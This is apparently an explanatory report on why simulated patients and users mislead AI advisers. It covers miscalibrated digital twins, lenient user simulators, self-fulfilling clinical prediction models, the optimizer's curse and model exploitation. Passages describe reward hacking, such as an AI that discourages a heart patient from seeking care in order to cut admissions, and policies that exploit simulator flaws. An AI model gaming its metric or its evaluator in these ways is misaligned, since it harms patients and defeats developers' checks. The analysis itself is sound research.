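Peng and colleagues also identified five patterns in the errors: insufficient individuation, stereotyping, representation bias, ideological bias and hyper-rationality. They were mainly thinking of social science, where a distorted average is a serious problem. The errors rank differently in importance when advising one person.

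The simulated twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the answer of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own, and closer still to the answer of a model given only the person's demographics. This is bad for individual advice because a recommendation that seems to be about the patient would really be about a typical woman of her age and background.

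People far from the average are most at risk from a miscalibrated simulator. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave older language models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions. For people with very high or very low scores, the predictions often stayed near the middle.

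Peng and colleagues found that the twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views, a pattern called representation bias. A patient with little money may also find it harder to get a second opinion. The twins' ideological biases would matter more to a pollster, but they could also affect patients. The twins' answers were more favourable to technology than people's, which could make a plan built around a monitoring app look more acceptable than it is.

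Hyper-rationality is probably the most dangerous of the five for the heart patient. The twins' answers showed knowledge that their human counterparts lacked and favoured the textbook choice where people often did not. A simulated patient that always acts on its knowledge of what salt does to a failing heart will stay on a low-salt diet that the real patient gives up in the second week.

Park and colleagues checked for the same distortions with a newer model, and the results were better, except that hyper-rationality didn't improve. Twins built from both interviews and surveys matched their own person's answers 73% of the time and a generic simulation's answers 64% of the time. Their accuracy varied by education no more than people's own consistency did. With demographics alone, the newer model was still mostly generic, so the improvement came from the interviews and surveys, and the test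 questions were fairly close to that material.

The team also ran five experiments in which people saw one of two versions of a scenario. Even the best-informed twins exaggerated how much the version mattered, typically by a factor of about five. Five experiments are few, but this kind of error matters when choosing a plan. If an AI asked such a twin how much weekly phone calls would improve her pill-taking, the answer could be several times too large.

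### Simulated users in conversation

Simulating a user is harder than simulating a person's survey answers, because the simulator has to make requests, react to mistakes and decide when the requests have been met. Many developers test their assistants on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks such as returning an order or changing a flight. One language model serves as the agent and another plays the customer. A program then checks whether the shop's or airline's final database is correct.

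In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had real people play the customer in 18 of the shopping tasks. They grouped the tasks into six levels by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer, from never to always. At each level, they measured the gap between that rate and the agent's success rate with real people. They then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more human conversations. This average, a form of calibration error, was 15.1 percentage points for US participants.

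The overall success rates were much closer. The agent succeeded 45% of the time with Americans, compared with 50% with the simulator, a rate fixed by the choice of tasks. As with the newborn score in Kenya, errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the agent succeeded 39% of the time with people. On tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 31% of the time with people. Chance may explain some of the 31-point gap, since the team ran each task only five times with the simulator, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five runs about a third of the time.

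The error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Changing the simulated customer from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the same agent's success rate across all the shopping tasks from 67% to 76%.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on all 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. A real customer might start by saying only that she needs help with a return, while a simulated one also gives her full name, email address and order number. When something went wrong, people complained, whereas simulators tended to politely try another approach. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15%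 for people.

The simulators also rated agents too generously. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the length of the scale. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. In a small trial, telling the simulator to behave more like the real participants improved some of its habits but lowered its overall realism score. In both studies, the real people were acting out a written task, and customers with their own money at stake may differ from the simulators even more.

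### Testing the tests

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, checked whether four existing sets of tests for user simulators could detect faults. They took a simulator that replayed real users' projects, such as building a web app, and made ten faulty versions of it. One version dropped the user's requirements, another approved broken work, and another excused one particular agent's mistakes. A good set of tests should score each faulty version lower than the original.

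Two of the four sets caught six of the ten faults, VISTA caught five, and the behavioural part of the index from the 31-simulator study caught none. VISTA did badly on gullible users, who approve broken work. Its best measure nearly always scored groups of gullible simulated users higher than normal groups, with an AUC of 0.01 for telling the two apart.

All four missed the simulator that favoured one agent, even though this changed the agents' ranking. For the ten plans, a fault like this would be worse than general friendliness. A simulated patient that is equally agreeable about every plan may not change their order, but one that is agreeable about only one plan moves it up the list, even if every conversation looks realistic.

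Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built their own set of tests, which compares how simulated and real users rank the agents and checks whether each simulated user keeps to the original person's goals. The tests detected all ten faults, but the standard was lenient, because the team designed the tests with these gaps in mind and counted a fault as detected if any one measure fell reliably. When half or fewer of the conversations contained approval of broken work, the measures of group behaviour detected it no better than chance.

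### Assistants that learn from simulated users

Some developers go further and train an assistant on simulated reactions, which turns the simulator's faults into lessons. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted to correct a weakness of ordinary training, which rewards the reply that looks best at the moment. An assistant trained that way tends to answer a vague request at once, when a question would have served the user better. Their method rewards a reply for what comes after it:

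reward of a reply = average score of the whole conversation, over several simulated continuations

The assistant drafts a reply, and GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, continues the conversation for a few turns. A program then scores the conversation for task success and for how engaging the assistant was, with a penalty for length. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This is the same procedure as comparing the ten plans, with replies in place of treatments. When 201 real people wrote documents with the assistant's help, they were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than with assistants that lacked this training.

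The usual way to train an assistant on human ratings, reinforcement learning from human feedback, favours answers that people rate highly. Someone who rates advice immediately can go only by how it sounds, so *RLHS* (2025) first shows the evaluator a simulated outcome of the advice. In three simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people, assistants trained this way were more useful than ones trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. The method depends on the simulated outcomes being roughly right and, according to the paper, is likely to have trouble where consequences unfold over many stages, as they do in heart failure.

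Training an assistant with simulated users does not necessarily make it better for real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. The copy trained with a role-playing language model won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so people showed no clear preference for it. Another copy, trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, won 58% against the untrained assistant and 57% against the copy trained with the role-playing model.

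Yet the first copy had seemed to improve greatly in simulation, where AI judges scored its conversations with its own role-player at 88.5 out of 100, up from 68.5 before training. With the fine-tuned simulator the rise was smaller, from 60.9 to 72.9. The first copy had learned to do well with one unusually easy role-player. CollabLLM also used a role-player, and people preferred the result, but it had a different reward and started from a different model. Training with a role-player can evidently help, but a high score with that role-player is poor evidence that the model has learned anything useful.

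An assistant trained with an overly agreeable simulator would learn bad habits. It gains nothing by asking questions if simulated users say everything they want in the first message, or by checking what it produces if they accept weak work. For example, if simulated patients always thank the assistant for a strict diet and promise to follow it, training would give it no reason to ask whether a patient cooks for herself, or to prefer an easier plan that she might follow.

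Suh and colleagues found that in longer conversations with the more realistic simulator, an assistant that had practised with an easier role-player fell further behind at each turn, as the simulator's follow-up messages became harder to deal with. They suggest testing every assistant on a simulator it has not trained with, which is much cheaper than recruiting people and can expose this kind of failure before anyone relies on the assistant's advice.

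## Why can an accurate simulator still recommend the wrong action?

A simulator can pass every accuracy test on past patients and still recommend an action that harms a new patient, because the records show only the results of the care doctors chose.

### Why asthma looked protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict pneumonia patients' risk of death. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. A less accurate method, which produced readable if-then rules, found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

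The rule matched the records. Doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below the average. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent home some of the patients who most needed to be admitted.

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger. The new patients with asthma would also have gone to intensive care, so the rule would have made the predictions more accurate.

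The neural networks had presumably also learned that asthma lowered risk. The team could correct them for asthma, for example by removing it from the inputs, but could not tell what else they had learned. If doctors also treated pregnant women more aggressively, a network might recommend sending them home too. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but as a single number that people could see and change.

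Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. It had a slightly higher AUC than the other methods they tried, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also got earlier and more intensive care. An expert can delete or reverse such a term, but the records contain little evidence of how large the corrected figure should be, because few patients with asthma went without intensive care.

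### The treatment paradox

When doctors give effective treatment to the patients in most danger, the records make that danger look smaller than it is. *Prediction models in obstetrics* (Cheong-See, Allotey and colleagues, 2016) calls this the *treatment paradox*. It can mislead a model during training, as it did with asthma, or make a sound model look bad in a later test.

Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, consider a model that correctly predicts patients' risk of an event if they go untreated. If researchers test it on patients who take a drug that lowers this risk, fewer have the event than predicted, so the model appears to overestimate risk.

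Suppose a model correctly gives 100 people a 20% risk of a heart attack and another 100 people a 5% risk. Based on these predictions, doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk, so 10 of them have heart attacks instead of 20. The model now seems to have overestimated that group's risk twofold, and its AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.59 because the two groups' risks are closer together. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such a model as a victim of its own success. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might switch it off.

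### Why adding the treatment to the model is not enough

Making the treatment one of the model's inputs, then running the model once with the treatment and once without, may not solve the problem. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a model of cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders. For one woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the predicted risk to 8%.

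An AI that treated these figures as two simulated futures would advise her to stop taking her tablets. But the difference between the figures is more likely due to confounding. People on the medication may have had earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which put them at higher risk but are not included in the model. A separate model built only from untreated people would not help, because its estimate for her would also be about 8%.

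Some models have no comparison group. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Every study included only patients who received ECMO, yet the main purpose of 11 was to help doctors decide who should start it.

Extra inputs can also introduce errors. In a model of covid-19 deaths based on the records of more than 17 million British adults, current smokers appeared to be at lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause. Comparing smokers and non-smokers with the same respiratory health leaves out the harm that smoking does by damaging the lungs. Non-smokers with lung disease may also differ in other ways, such as having a genetic weakness that makes covid-19 more dangerous. The researchers had warned against interpreting the result as cause and effect,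 but policy-makers at first interpreted it that way, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

More records of the same kind would make the estimate of the misleading 8% more precise but would not correct it. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* that no test on the data can rule out a hidden confounder, and that the resulting error can persist however many patients the records cover.

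### A harmful rule with a better AUC

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, the model changes who gets treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that this change can harm patients even as the model's AUC rises.

Their example is a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre wants to use it less. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and decides to keep radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival, assuming the side effects are more justifiable for them. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the new rule withholds it from the patients it would help.

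To see what happens to the AUC, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy does not affect survival in those with slow tumours.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow tumours: alive at six months | Fast tumours: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80 | 50 | 0.66 |
| Only patients with slow tumours | 80 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Only patients with fast tumours | 80 | 50 | 0.66 |

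For a model that makes only two different predictions, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of patients who died who had fast tumours. When everyone gets radiotherapy, this is ½ × (80/130 + 50/70), or about 0.66. Under the centre's new rule, it is ½ × (80/110 + 70/90), or about 0.75. The model ranks patients better under the new rule because twenty more patients with fast tumours die, which widens the difference in survival between the two groups.

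Giving radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing tumours would have halved its use without causing any extra deaths. The AUC would have stayed at 0.66, so anyone who chose between the two rules by AUC would have picked the harmful one.

### When a rising AUC means harm

The proof covers a simple setting. Patients differ in one feature with two possible values, such as a slow or fast tumour. There is one treatment, which a patient either gets or does not, and one outcome, which either happens or does not. Before they have the model, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, which means they treat one group and not the other. The mix of patients stays the same.

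Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *harmful* to a group if the group's outcomes are worse after deployment than before. They call a model and its threshold *self-fulfilling* if the AUC stays the same or rises after deployment.

If the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group, the model is always self-fulfilling. An example is a model that predicts survival when the treatment helps some patients and hurts none. The rule causes harm if it takes treatment away from a group that was benefiting, or gives treatment to a group that is hurt by it. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on old records, so even an excellent external validation cannot rule out harm.

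| What the model predicts, and who gets treatment | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome; treat patients likely to have it | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| A good outcome; treat patients likely to have it | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome; treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome; treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

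Only one group's treatment changes in each case, so a change in the AUC shows whether that group did better or worse. At the cancer centre (top row), patients with slow tumours still get radiotherapy, so the gap between the groups can widen only if patients with fast tumours do worse. In the heart attack example (bottom row), the AUC fell because the high-risk group did better.

In calculations covering many combinations of risk and treatment effect, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

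Real hospitals seldom fit the table neatly, because doctors usually treat some patients and not others even without a model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that situation, and models with more than two kinds of patient, to later work. They recommend the table only for cases where a hospital has already started using a model without a proper evaluation and needs to judge whether the model did harm.

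This problem predates AI. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses it in coma patients. If doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support for that reason, the patient dies, and the prediction appears correct even if the patient would have recovered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates cases in which the patient would have recovered from those in which the patient would have died anyway and the prediction affected only how they died. Both look the same in the records, so doctors have difficulty learning from their mistakes.

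### What happens to calibration

Calibration would have exposed the change at the cancer centre. The model gave patients with fast tumours a 50% chance of survival, but under the new rule only 30% survived. A second theorem by van Amsterdam and colleagues generalises this point. For each group of patients:

change in outcome rate = change in share treated × effect of treatment

For patients with fast tumours, the outcome rate changes by (0 − 1) × (50% − 30%), a fall of 20 percentage points. A model that was well calibrated before deployment stays well calibrated only if the outcome rate in each group does not change. This requires that each group either gets the same treatment as before or is unaffected by the treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

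The model can still be useful if patients care about more than the predicted outcome. Suppose the centre gives radiotherapy only to patients with fast tumours. Survival stays at 80% and 50%, and the model remains perfectly calibrated, but 100 patients avoid the side effects.

The theorem also depends on each group having its own prediction. A real model may give many different patients the same 70% chance of doing well. If a new treatment raises that chance by ten points for half of them and lowers it by ten points for the others, 70% will still do well. The model will look as well calibrated as before, even though the decision has helped some patients and harmed others.

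A loss of calibration also doesn't prove that a model changed anything. For example, the Kenyan newborn score predicted too many deaths in new hospitals partly because the babies there were different.

The theorem does not apply to a simulator that correctly predicts the outcome of each action separately. Such a simulator would give patients with fast tumours a 50% chance with radiotherapy and 30% without it. Both figures would stay correct whichever rule the centre adopted, and comparing them would show whom to treat. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends this kind of model partly because it is less likely to lose accuracy when doctors act on it.

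### The same forecast, opposite decisions

A forecast can also mislead someone who is wrong about how the patients in its training data were treated. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts a cancer patient has two months to live. If the patients in the training data had minimal treatment, a stronger treatment might extend her life, but if they had the strongest treatment available, palliative care may be kinder.

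Nyberg and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees a forecast for a patient, uses it to update her beliefs about how well the treatment works, and then chooses between two doses. The forecasts came from a suitable model that had learned from 1,000 past patients. They improved her decisions in some settings, but a single wrong belief, such as one about how doctors had treated the past patients, could make the results worse than if she had seen no forecast.

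A doctor might ask where the two-month figure came from. An AI that receives the figure from another program needs to know this too, and so does the patient who reads the AI's answer.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Social scientists recognised this problem long before hospitals used AI. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing a forecast could prevent it from coming true. Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that a forecast could influence events and still be right on average. Researchers now call a prediction that changes what it predicts a *performative prediction*, a term from *Performative Prediction* (2020).

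Perdomo proves that an algorithm can efficiently find well-calibrated predictions no matter how the predictions affect the outcomes. The algorithm makes predictions, observes what happens after people react to them, and corrects itself. A model can thus be well calibrated after deployment even if it has changed outcomes a great deal. This doesn't contradict the radiotherapy theorem, which applies only when the same model is well calibrated both before and after deployment.

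*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example in which retraining hides the harm a model causes. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients do not get it, and they die. When developers retrain the model on the new records, its prediction for such patients falls to 0%. The new prediction matches the records, but ECMO might have saved some of these patients.

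Research on performative prediction uses two standards for judging a model:

- A model is *stable* if no alternative would better predict the outcomes that occur while this model is in use.
- A model is *optimal* if its error is no larger than that of any alternative, with each model judged on the outcomes that its own use would produce.

The retrained ECMO model is stable because, when all the patients die, no other model could be more accurate than one that predicts a 0% chance of survival. Perdomo constructs an extreme case in which a model is stable and perfectly calibrated, yet explains none of the variation in outcomes, and no alternative has a larger error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) similarly finds that methods for reaching a stable model can produce the worst one available.

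Even an optimal model can be bad for patients if it is judged only on accuracy. A common measure of error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of survival and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not. When everyone at the cancer centre gets radiotherapy, correct predictions of 80% and 50% have an average squared error of 0.205. Under the harmful rule, a retrained model would correctly predict 80% and 30%, with an error of only 0.185. Outcomes are easier to predict when the death rate is close to 100% than when it is near 50%, so a model rewarded for accuracy can score better by giving worse advice. Perdomo notes that developers can instead choose a measure that rewards good outcomes.

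### When an AI's advice affects its own score

The same loop can start when a user simulator predicts that the heart patient would not keep to a low-salt diet. The AI leaves the diet out of her options, so nobody explains it to her or helps her plan meals, and she keeps eating salty food. Her records then match the prediction. If developers retrain the simulator on those records, the AI becomes even less likely to suggest the diet to the next patient like her.

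In pharmaphorum's *Why relying on AI outcome models may not be a good idea*, a Professor Harrison responds to the radiotherapy paper with a similar example. A hospital with too few physiotherapists reserves intensive rehabilitation for the patients predicted to recover best. The others get fewer sessions and less encouragement, and recover more slowly, as the model predicted.

An AI's predictions can match every outcome it is able to check while its recommendations still do harm. Suppose 100 patients like the heart patient switch from usual care to the new plan because the AI predicts that 78% will be alive and out of hospital after a year on the plan, compared with 70% on usual care. A year later, exactly 78 are alive and out of hospital, but nobody has observed how these patients would have done on usual care. If 80 would have been alive and out of hospital, the AI's advice made the result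 worse by two patients. Detecting this harm would require evidence about similar patients who stayed on usual care, ideally from a trial that randomly assigned which doctors could use the AI.

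## Why does picking the best simulated future pick out the simulator's errors?

Suppose a simulator has learned from perfect randomised trials and is right on average about every plan. An AI that recommends the plan with the best simulated result will still tend to overestimate that plan's benefit. Each estimate contains some chance error, and a plan is more likely to rank first if its error makes it look better.

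### Ten equally good plans

Imagine that all ten plans would really give the heart patient a 70% chance of a good outcome. The simulator's estimate for each plan is off by a random amount, too high as often as too low, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About two thirds of such estimates fall within 5 points of the truth. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, so the best-looking plan will show about 77.7%:

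70 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 77.7

Even if the simulator gets usual care exactly right, the best of the nine alternatives will show about 77.4%. The eight-point lead that made the AI recommend a change is therefore close to what we should expect if none of the alternatives is better than usual care.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that someone who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. Auctions have a similar "winner's curse". The builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

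The curse doesn't necessarily make the choice a bad one. The problem, according to a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), is that the estimate of what the choice will achieve is inflated. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the plan with the highest one is still the best bet. But the heart patient might accept a new plan's side effects for a benefit of eight points but not for one.

Real differences between the plans reduce the disappointment, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. They had simulated choices among three options with evenly spaced true values, but a programming error made the disappointment look too small. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the corrected figures. If the simulator's errors are 5 points and the three plans' true values are 5 points apart, the AI would overestimate its chosen plan by an average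 of 2.7 points, compared with 1.1 in the original paper, and would pick the best plan 73% of the time. If the plans were 10 points apart, the overestimate would be about 1 point and the AI would pick the best plan 92% of the time.

### More plans and longer sequences

The expected overestimate grows with the number of plans. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, quotes a textbook's figures of 0.85 standard deviations for three options and about two for thirty. For the heart patient, with every plan truly at 70% and errors of 5 points, this gives:

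| Plans the AI compares | Average estimate for the best-looking plan |
|---|---|
| 3 | 74.2% |
| 10 | 77.7% |
| 30 | 80.2% |
| 100 | 82.5% |
| 1,000 | 86.2% |

Simulating a plan takes very little compute, so a developer may want to let the AI search thousands of combinations of drugs, doses and visits. In this example, the wider search improves the recommended plan's predicted outcome without improving the patient's actual outcome.

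The overestimate grows when the AI plans a sequence of decisions. Suppose it plans four quarterly decisions with ten options each, and each decision adds an independent error of 2.5 points. The error for any one year-long sequence is still 5 points, because independent errors partly cancel (√4 × 2.5 = 5). But the AI picks the option with the highest estimate four times, which adds 1.54 × 2.5 points each time, or 15.4 points in total, so the best-looking year will show about 85.4%. The blog post describes the same problem in decision trees, where an analyst who picks the best-looking option at every branch and then averages those estimates over the tree will overestimate the whole tree's value. Policies that researchers derive from old records, such as those for treating sepsis, can look too good for this reason among others.

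These calculations assume that the errors are independent. If the simulator is six points too high for every plan, perhaps because it was trained on healthier patients, the ranking doesn't change and selection adds nothing to the error. If half of the variance in the errors is shared by all ten plans, the expected overestimate falls from 7.7 points to 5.4.

They also assume that the simulator is equally accurate for every plan, which is seldom true. Suppose that all nine plans truly give 70%. Eight of them are common, and the simulator's error for each is only 2 points. Few patients have been on the ninth, so its error is 10 points. The ninth plan will have the highest estimate about 39% of the time, compared with 11% if all nine had equal errors, and its estimate will then average about 80%. An AI that picks the highest number therefore favors the plans with the least evidence.

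### Shrinking the eight points

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each estimate with what was already known about how much such options differ. Bayesian statistics represents this earlier knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true value before anyone sees the estimate.

Suppose that usual care really gives 70%, and that the true success rates of alternative plans are spread around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the simulator's error is 5 points, the best estimate of the new plan's benefit is:

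8 × 2² / (2² + 5²) = 8 × 4/29 ≈ 1.1 points

The correction keeps only 14% of the eight points, because errors account for most of the variation among the simulator's estimates. There is still about a 72% chance that the new plan is better than usual care, but the expected benefit may be too small to justify the side effects. With this prior, the best of nine alternatives would show about 78% on average, so the AI's result is ordinary.

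If every plan has the same prior and the same error, the correction shrinks all the estimates in proportion and keeps their order. It can change the choice when the errors differ. Suppose the simulator gives another plan 75%, with an error of only 1 point because many patients have been on it. Its lead over usual care shrinks from five points to four, which puts it at 74%, while the new plan falls from 78% to 71.1%. The AI should then recommend the plan at 74%, even though its simulated result was lower.

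The correction depends heavily on the prior. If the true rates varied by 5 points instead of 2, the new plan's benefit would be 4 points, and if they varied by 10, it would be 6.4. Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* asked where such a prior should come from. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, which is about choosing between funding opportunities, argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when people poorly understand their uncertainty.

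This is a fair objection to treating 1.1 points as exact, but refusing to use a prior doesn't avoid the problem, because taking the eight points at face value amounts to assuming that care plans differ enormously in how well they work. Earlier trials of similar changes in heart failure care could show whether that is plausible. A more serious limitation is that this calculation assumes the errors average out to zero. If confounding makes the new plan look ten points better than it is, shrinking the estimate reduces that bias but doesn't remove it.

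### Policies that succeed only in the simulator

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns a policy by trying actions and receiving numerical scores called rewards. Training in the real world can be slow or dangerous, so researchers often train the program in a learned simulator. It may try millions of action sequences there, a far more thorough search than comparing ten plans. *Model exploitation* occurs when the program settles on actions that score well only because the simulator is wrong about them.

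*World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, contains a well-known example. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a video game where monsters throw fireballs at the player from across a room. They used these recordings to build a simulator of the game, then trained a player entirely inside it. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100.

In early experiments, the player found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick worked in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that policies that exploit these flaws usually lead to situations unlike those in the training data, where the simulator is wrong. Their player could also read the simulator's internal state, which made the flaws easier to find.

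They then varied how much randomness the simulator added to each step, using a setting called temperature, and trained a new player each time.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the player scored nearly perfectly in the simulator but slightly worse than random play in the real game. The simulated monsters never fired at this setting, whatever the player did, so the player had no reason to learn to dodge. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the simulator harder to exploit, but too much randomness made it too hard to learn from.

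Scores in the simulator couldn't be used to choose the best temperature, because the players that scored highest there did worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could find it because they could test each player in 100 rounds of the real game. An AI comparing care plans has no equivalent test, and its best simulated result may be the least trustworthy.

### Rankings that reality reverses

Researchers used the term model exploitation for years without a formal definition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proposes one based on rankings. Let J(A) be the average total reward of policy A in reality and Ĵ(A) its average total reward in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies A and B for which:

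J(A) > J(B) and Ĵ(B) > Ĵ(A)

The simulator scores plan B above plan A, although A is better. A simulator that scores every plan ten points too high is badly calibrated, but it still ranks the plans correctly. An error of one point on a single plan can reverse its order with another plan if their true scores are less than a point apart. A measure of average accuracy can therefore miss the problem.

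A policy can mix actions, for example by giving one drug to 60% of patients in a certain state and another drug to the other 40%, and these shares can change by tiny amounts. The paper's main theorem applies to any set that includes a policy of this kind and every slightly different version of it. It shows that a simulator reverses the order of at least one pair of policies in the set unless its ranking matches the real one exactly, or all the policies are equally good in reality or in the simulator.

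If a slight adjustment to a policy improves the real outcome but worsens the simulated one, the simulator ranks the old and new policies in the reverse of their real order. If no such adjustment exists anywhere in a region, the same adjustments improve both the real and simulated outcomes there. The paper proves that the real and simulated rankings must then match for all policies, because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials, and a relationship between such functions that holds in one region extends to the rest. Searching only among good policies doesn't help, since the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any small margin of the best one.

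The theorem guarantees only that a reversed pair exists. The two policies could differ by a thousandth of a point, and the policy an AI picks could be excellent. The proof also assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite and that the policy can observe the state. Real patients have blood pressures that vary continuously and illnesses that go undetected, and the paper leaves such cases to later work.

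The theorem also does not apply to a fixed list of ten plans, because the list contains no slight variations. In some tasks, every possible simulator ranks a short list correctly. The paper gives an example with three policies, one that earns the full reward in every state, one that never earns any, and one in between. No error about what happens next can change their order. Nobody knows a general condition that would show in advance which short lists are safe, so whether the simulator reverses any of the 45 pairs among the ten plans depends on the plans and the simulator's errors.

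### The difference from reward hacking

The definition is deliberately modelled on one that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for *reward hacking*, in which a program scores well on the measure its designers chose but does badly at what they wanted. For example, an AI that tries to minimise hospital admissions might discourage the heart patient from calling for help when she is ill, and its prediction that she will stay out of hospital may be accurate. Model exploitation differs in that the prediction is wrong, even if the goal is right.

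*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that for every case of model exploitation, there is a second reward that produces the same reversal with a perfect simulator. But a reversal caused by changing the reward can't always be reproduced by changing the simulator. If the reward depends only on the action, and not on what happens afterwards, two rewards can conflict even though each gives the same ranking in every simulator.

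Skalse and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any finite set of policies has some imperfect substitute for the true reward that never ranks two of the policies in the opposite order. The 2026 paper corrects a small gap in these conditions and then shows that they don't guarantee the same for simulators. A reward can be any number, and changing it changes a policy's value proportionally, whereas a simulator's probabilities must add up to 1, and changing one of them affects every later step.

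### How far ahead a simulator can safely look

Tiny reversals hardly matter to a patient, so the paper also defines a weaker standard. A simulator is *ε-exploitable* if there are two policies, A and B, such that A is actually better by more than ε but the simulator scores B higher by more than ε. If ε is one month of life, for example, the simulator must predict that B gives the patient over a month more than A when A actually gives over a month more than B.

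Whether this can happen depends on the simulator's error at each step and on how many steps matter. The paper measures the error with δ, the largest amount by which the simulator misjudges the probability of any event at the next step, across all states and actions. The number of steps that matter is the *effective horizon*, h = 1/(1 − γ), where each step counts γ times as much as the one before. With a γ of 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps.

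The *simulation lemma*, a result that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits how far a policy's simulated value can be from its real value. Lobel and Parr found the tightest possible version in 2024. For rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, and a simulator that has the rewards right, it is:

|J(A) − Ĵ(A)| ≤ h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

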